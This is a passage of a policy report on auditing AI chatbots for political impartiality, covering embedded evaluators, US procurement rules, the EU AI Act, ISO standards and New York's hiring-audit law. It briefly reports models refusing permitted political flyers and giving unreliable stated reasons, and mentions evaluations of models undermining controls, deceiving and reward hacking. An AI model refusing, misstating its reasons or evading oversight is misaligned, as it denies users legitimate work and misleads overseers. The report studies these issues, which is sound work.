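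The upper levels are less relevant because they exist largely to detect secret training runs and hidden computing hardware, which have little to do with whether a chatbot writes equally good letters for both camps. A higher level also can't settle what impartiality means. Two auditors who disagree about whether the right test is equal treatment or equal approval would still disagree if both had full access.

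Even AAL-1 costs far more than a town could spend on one ballot. The developer could pay for a model audit that many councils rely on, while each council pays only for tests of its own instructions, documents and questions. This split would be sensible as long as the developer's audit covered political bias. The scheme's four types of risk are misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security and harmful social effects such as addiction. A chatbot's political slant could count as unintended behaviour, but only if someone decides to include it.

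### A trial of the whole process

Proposals for AI audits are much more common than trials of them. Kim and colleagues built a prototype audit and tried it on two real systems. They call it "assurance" because it examines how people built a system as well as what it does, and aims to help the developers improve the system. It has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a project, interview questions for each role, a grid for grading each stage from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and a report template.

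The final verdict takes one of four forms:

- The auditor did not have adequate access.
- Access was adequate, but the system falls short of basic expectations.
- The system meets basic expectations, without evidence of best practice.
- The system meets best practice.

One pilot covered a private company's abandoned tool for tagging business documents. The researchers interviewed four people and learned that managers had pushed the project largely to show that the business was doing something with AI. Nobody had properly consulted the employees who were supposed to use the tool, and they responded badly to it in testing. An auditor who had asked about users' needs at the start could have saved the company most of the cost.

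The second pilot is closer to a public decision. A government agency was testing a tool to help allocate housing assistance, and the researchers interviewed seven people who built, managed or used it. One user wanted to know how the tool affected people afterwards but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, so some early decisions were hard to reconstruct. A council should therefore record why it chose its chatbot's instructions, since the official who wrote them may have left before an audit.

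The researchers also showed the prototype to six experts in AI auditing or governance, who found it comprehensive and easy to learn. Some worried that different auditors would judge the same system differently, which a standard is supposed to prevent. The researchers did not test this by giving two auditors the same system. Another expert could not imagine any past employer agreeing to an outside review, because internal teams know the business better.

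Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory, and it has large gaps. They collected no data on the systems' performance or results, so the pilots tested only the half of the method that deals with process. A real audit without such data might have to end with "inadequate access" on their scale. They also interviewed nobody who was seeking housing. One user of the housing tool doubted that housing seekers would understand the questions at all, so a council that adopts the method would need to rewrite the questions for tenants and involve affected people from the start.

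### Auditors inside AI companies

The auditors with the deepest access now work inside the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so outsiders should examine the material and publish their conclusions. It also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

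Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. However, the company can make them redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). How much narrower this power is than a veto depends on who decides what is sensitive.

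OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will examine how well OpenAI's models follow their intended goals, as well as the company's safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work on site within an agreed scope, under rules on conflicts of interest and disputes. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

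The projects are short and specific. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people from the organisation will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI has agreed that they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, which lets readers judge a report partly by what the auditors were not allowed to see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly).

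OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same criticism but welcomes the pilot because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. That seems fair for a first phase, although six weeks is a short time to learn how a company works and then criticise it.

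Gyges (2026) criticises Anthropic's arrangement more harshly, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Gyges says that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, although a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

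On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, neither company's arrangement could score above 2 for control of the auditor, because a 3 requires a third party to appoint the auditor and guarantee access. Gyges is right about that weakness, but the access still has some value because an evaluator without legal powers can publish an embarrassing finding or announce that the company has ended the arrangement. The threat of publicity works best on matters the public already watches.

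Neither the companies nor their assessors have announced political impartiality as a subject of review. The closest subject is Transluce's review of tests for manipulation, which could catch a model that misleads its users but not one that writes better letters for one political side. Checks for political bias would be fairly easy to add. An embedded assessor could rerun a sample of the developer's paired requests, read the failures and report whether the published score is right. Each council would still have to test its own chatbot.

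## What governments and standards bodies require

Probably no law would make the depot council test its chatbot's answers for political balance. The closest requirement is a US government rule that covers only the models federal agencies buy. Most other rules concern how an organisation manages AI in general. New York City made independent bias audits compulsory for hiring software, but few audits appeared.

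### The US federal rule

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 in July 2025. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directs agencies to buy only language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
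- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The neutrality principle bars intentional bias, so compliance depends more on the developer's aims than on the model's answers. The Dutch election chatbots, whose bias was not deliberate, might well have passed. The order also lets vendors satisfy the principle through transparency, for example by disclosing the system prompt.

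The White House budget office supplied the details in December 2025. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets two levels of disclosure. Agencies must ask every vendor for the first level. They may ask for the second if they need more information, as they might for a chatbot that the public will use.

| Minimum disclosures | Enhanced disclosures (examples) |
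|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | System prompts, and training steps that affect factual accuracy |
| A summary "card" for the model, system or data | Results and methods of the vendor's bias tests |
| User guides and similar resources | What the content filters block |
| A way for users to report biased answers to the vendor | Changes that a reseller made, or that anyone made to comply with another government's rules |

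Agencies also need a process for their own staff to report answers that break the principles. The vendor's channel can be a general email inbox. Contracts must make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach the agency has identified. Under the order, the vendor then pays for removing the system. The memorandum exempts national security systems and AI that a contractor uses incidentally, and it expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

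The White House memorandum sets no test or pass mark. According to Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law firm's analysis, the memorandum doesn't prohibit any particular model and only requires information from vendors. A vendor could meet the minimum with a model card that reports no political test. At the enhanced level, the memorandum mentions matched prompts on political topics as an example, but the vendor picks the questions and the grader, so it could choose a lenient grader.

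The budget office had decent reasons for this light touch. The order told it to allow for technical limitations and avoid "over-prescription", and there was no agreed test it could have imposed. But two agencies can now read the same documents about the same model and reach opposite conclusions, both acceptable under the rule.

### How agencies have applied the rule

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, goes further than the memorandum. It includes a contract clause under which a system may not "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. This covers unintended bias. Contractors must test for such bias, with matched prompts where feasible, and re-verify compliance every year or as often as the government specifies. They must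 also give advance notice of material changes likely to affect neutrality.

If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at no extra cost. A contractor that doesn't fix it in time may lose payments, have parts of its system suspended, get a bad performance record or lose the contract. Before the purchase, the office that wants the system must complete an impact assessment that covers bias testing and human oversight.

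The letter calls for minimum accuracy thresholds in each purchase but sets none for bias, so officials have reasonable discretion over what counts as "systematic". The clause also doesn't make clear who writes the test questions, which it describes as contractor-provided, government-approved and "Government-defined". Contractors give the government a summary of the results only on request, and neither has to publish it. The letter doesn't yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

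By contrast, the final version of the General Services Administration (GSA) contract clause dropped most of the "unbiased AI principles" language that the June 2026 draft had kept (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for removal costs is capped at 25% of the affected order.

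The GSA clause also explicitly allows the government to run its own automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and to suspend a model at any time. This could be an improvement on reading vendors' documents, but the clause doesn't specify the tests or a failing score. It took effect on 19 October as a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

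A day later the Pentagon issued its own guidance. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates that each part of the department can adapt to the risk of a purchase. Compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but officials judge it from information the contractor provides, which tends to be less detailed the further the contractor is from the original developer. The same model could therefore be subject to yearly bias tests at the Department of Energy, a "reasonable efforts" standard under a GSA contract, and whatever wording a Pentagon office selects.

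No agency appears to have publicly ended a contract for breach of the two principles. Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic" in early 2026, but that dispute was about how the government could use the company's models, not about political bias. The lack of cases could mean that vendors comply, that officials aren't checking, or that officials settle problems privately, but outsiders can't tell which without published test results.

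### Who decides what counts as neutral

The order's case is stronger than its title might suggest. It accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI, but argues that as a buyer it has a duty not to pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. One of its examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. Those were factual errors, whatever the motive, and an agency that uses AI to explain policy to the public has good reason to avoid them. The enhanced disclosures are also useful, because an outside auditor would want most of them.

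The main objection is that the government defining neutrality has a stake in the answers. Politicians want models to describe their record favourably, and the officials who judge compliance work for those politicians. The order's wording supports this concern, because its only example of a dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" and it gives none from the political right. Under that heading it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. People research and debate how far these concepts explain, for example, differences in mortgage lending. If a model set out the evidence on both sides, one official could consider it truth-seeking and another ideological. M-26-04 omits the reference to diversity, but the order still contains it.

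A coalition of civil liberties groups raised similar objections to GSA's June draft. They warned that the draft invoked "objectivity" and "historical accuracy" without explaining how to measure them (Electronic Privacy Information Center [EPIC], 2026). The draft would also have let the government judge models against its own benchmarks, with the vendor's contract at risk. The coalition feared that developers would change their models to suit the administration in office.

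GSA's final clause addresses part of this. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who welcomed the changes and thinks they reflect how "unworkable" the original requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a coalition member, sees less room for political misuse than before, but thinks an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias, but worries that people could interpret the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" very differently.

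A government test could push vendors to bias their models even if no official makes a threat. If a large contract depends on a test that a vendor has never seen, the easiest precaution is to make the model agree with whoever runs the test. Vendors could confine this to a government version by changing only that version's instructions. But if they change the underlying model, a council that buys the same model gets the same bias.

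Agencies could keep requiring disclosure documents but have people with no stake in the answers write the tests. If that is too much for a government, officials could at least publish the questions, pair each one with its opposite, and announce what score counts as failing before testing begins.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed policy about AI companies that distort factual answers for ideological reasons. It singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, a law against algorithmic discrimination, as appearing to coerce companies into altering outputs to advance the state's ideology. The FTC thus treats as distortion a correction for bias that another government would call fair. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, considers the commission's premise speculative and contrasts it with evidence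 that models seem to shield repressive governments from criticism.

### Signs of state influence on models

For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about places with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about places with restrictive ones. Suzor, in *An Export We Don’t Want*, lists the restrictive group as Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, and the permissive group as Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

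The requests came from an internet address in Australia and went to models hosted mainly in the United States, so the restrictive countries' laws did not bind the person asking. Yet Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Other models claimed a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused.

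When the Board asked for opinions instead of flyers, refusal rates didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the answers did. Models were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often because of the danger. That advice may be sensible for someone in Riyadh, so a difference between countries isn't necessarily censorship.

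The study is limited by its small number of prompts and by having only five places in each group, so one place can change the average substantially. If models refused 90% of requests about one restrictive country and 20% about the other four, the average would be 34%. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* describes the Board as Meta-funded, which means the Board was testing its funder's products alongside those of competitors. The Board could not determine whether the cause was training data, safety training, deliberate restrictions or some mixture.

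The results suggest that a state's restrictions can show up in a model's answers to people far outside its borders, but they don't prove that any government pressured a developer, let alone that US purchasing rules have changed a model. The Board wants AI companies to publish how they respond to government requests that affect their models. M-26-04 includes a similar item at its enhanced level, but it covers only the rules of governments "other than the U.S. Federal Government", so a vendor that adjusted its model to please the US government would have nothing to report under it.

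Auditors can look for such influence without knowing its cause. For the depot vote, they could ask the model for equally harsh flyers about the council, the developer and the residents' group, and compare how often it refuses. For a national model, they could make the same requests about the governing party and the opposition before and after a change of government. If the model refuses more requests about whichever party is governing both times, it is favouring whoever holds power.

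### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classifies many systems by their intended purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. The list excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans a campaign's logistics.

Suppose the depot vote took place in an EU town and counted as a referendum. A chatbot that a campaign group built to win votes for the homes would be high-risk. The council's chatbot, intended only to explain the plan, probably would not be, even if it unintentionally swayed thousands of people. Tools that summarise a consultation or advise a bank on shareholder votes aren't listed as high-risk for that reason alone. The Act therefore places the strictest rules on the openly partisan adviser, which voters already have reason to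 distrust, and may not apply those rules to the supposedly neutral one.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documents and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and security, and monitor the system after launch. A public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses most kinds of high-risk system. None of these duties requires measuring balance between political camps. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does prohibit discrimination over political opinion, so an auditor could argue that the bias checks should cover such discrimination, but a provider could easily read the Act more narrowly.

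The provider of an election system also assesses itself. Under what the Act calls internal control, it checks its own quality system and documents, declares that the product conforms, and registers it in an EU database. Only providers of certain biometric systems can choose between this and assessment by an outside "notified body", and they must use the outside body if they haven't fully applied recognised standards. Self-assessment seems the wrong choice for election systems, because the losing side has an obvious reason to doubt the provider's word.

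A 2026 amendment postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the main relevant duty for an ordinary election chatbot is to make clear that people are talking to an AI.

### Guidance in the UK and Australia

Britain relies mostly on guidance. The government's AI Risk Management Toolkit, published in 2026 for public-sector teams, recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" and logs that make a system auditable. Ghanem and Al-Bander object that it doesn't specify how independent those people should be or how much a log proves. A colleague outside the project team could qualify, but would rank low on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of auditor independence.

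The UK government also wants a market of outside auditors. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published by DSIT in September 2025, compares three options: certifying individual auditors, certifying their methods and accrediting whole firms. DSIT chose to begin with individual auditors, through a code of ethics and a skills framework, and promised £11 million for research into new ways of checking AI. This makes sense while the methods are unsettled, because an accreditor would have few agreed standards to judge a firm against. But the roadmap does not require anyone to hire an auditor.

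Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, a September 2026 press release, argues that Britain has no effective and coherent mandatory rules to make public-sector AI respect human rights. Data protection and equality law do protect the personal information of residents who use a council's chatbot and guard against discrimination over characteristics such as race and disability. But the chatbot could give a slanted account of a planning ballot without breaking either law.

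The Australian Government's *The 10 guardrails* is also a voluntary standard and creates no new legal duties. In October 2025 the government updated it with simpler guidance containing six practices. Several of the guardrails would make a good checklist for the depot. The council would test the chatbot against written acceptance criteria before launch, keep records that let third parties check compliance, give residents a way to challenge the system, and consult those affected. The criteria provide a pass mark, which the US memorandum lacks, but each organisation sets its own, so a council could require 95% on matched letters or only that the chatbot stay online.

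### What ISO certificates cover

A vendor bidding for the council's contract may advertise a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. Such a system consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI work. The standard also requires the organisation to consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. To grant the certificate, an auditor confirms that these processes exist and meet the standard. The certificate doesn't show that a particular chatbot is even-handed, accurate or good for the town, because a vendor could follow an excellent procedure for reviewing bias and still set itself a lenient target.

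ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, including their competence and impartiality. "Impartiality" here means that the certifier has no conflict of interest. A council that reads "certified by an impartial body" might easily think it means that the council's chatbot is impartial.

The certificates are still useful because an organisation with a working management system is more likely to have kept the logs and change records that a real audit needs. The council should ask which parts of the business the certificate covers, then request the test results separately.

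### New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced from July 2023, requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

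The central measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Local Law 144 fixes this measure, so two auditors with the same data should get the same number. No one can promise this for audits of political bias. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.2 and still be allowed to use the tool under that law, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

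For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. Nobody knows how many of the rest broke the law, because some may not have used a tool that the law covers.

That uncertainty comes largely from the law itself, which applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor, count for more than any other, or override human conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool fits this definition and don't have to publish their reasoning. An employer that says a recruiter weighs the score along with everything else can conclude that it doesn't need an audit.

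Publishing a poor ratio could also invite a discrimination claim, while fines ran from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones. Although fines could accumulate daily, companies may have thought publishing nothing would be less expensive, especially since the city mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that the city had received only two complaints in about two years. Applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know is being used. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

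An audit law for governance AI could fail in the same way. If it covered only chatbots that "substantially influence" a vote, most operators would say that theirs only inform people. A better trigger would be a plain fact, such as whether a public body offers the chatbot to voters during a ballot campaign. The law could require operators that claim an exemption to publish their reasons, and the regulator could check a random sample without waiting for complaints. Requiring publication of every completed audit, whatever the score, would also help.

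### The instruments compared

Only the US purchasing rules address political neutrality directly, and none of the instruments requires anyone to measure whether a system's advice left a community better off.

| Instrument | Who checks | What they check | Impartiality or benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | Agency staff, from vendors' documents | Disclosures about the model | Neither, unless the agency asks for bias scores |
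| Department of Energy clause | The contractor, with results to the government on request | Default behaviour and accuracy | Impartiality, with no pass mark |
| GSA clause | The government, if it chooses | Bias, truthfulness and "ideological content" | Possibly impartiality, by unspecified tests |
| EU AI Act, for election systems | The provider | Risks, data, records and human oversight | Neither directly |
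| UK toolkit | People outside the project team | Risks that the team identifies | Neither, unless the team lists it as a risk |
| Australian guardrails | The organisation, with records for third parties | Performance against its own criteria | Either, if the organisation chooses |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | The organisation's management system | Neither |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Those who oversee certification bodies | The certifier's competence and conflicts of interest | Neither |
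| Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | Selection rates by sex and race or ethnicity | Fairness between groups in hiring, with no pass mark |
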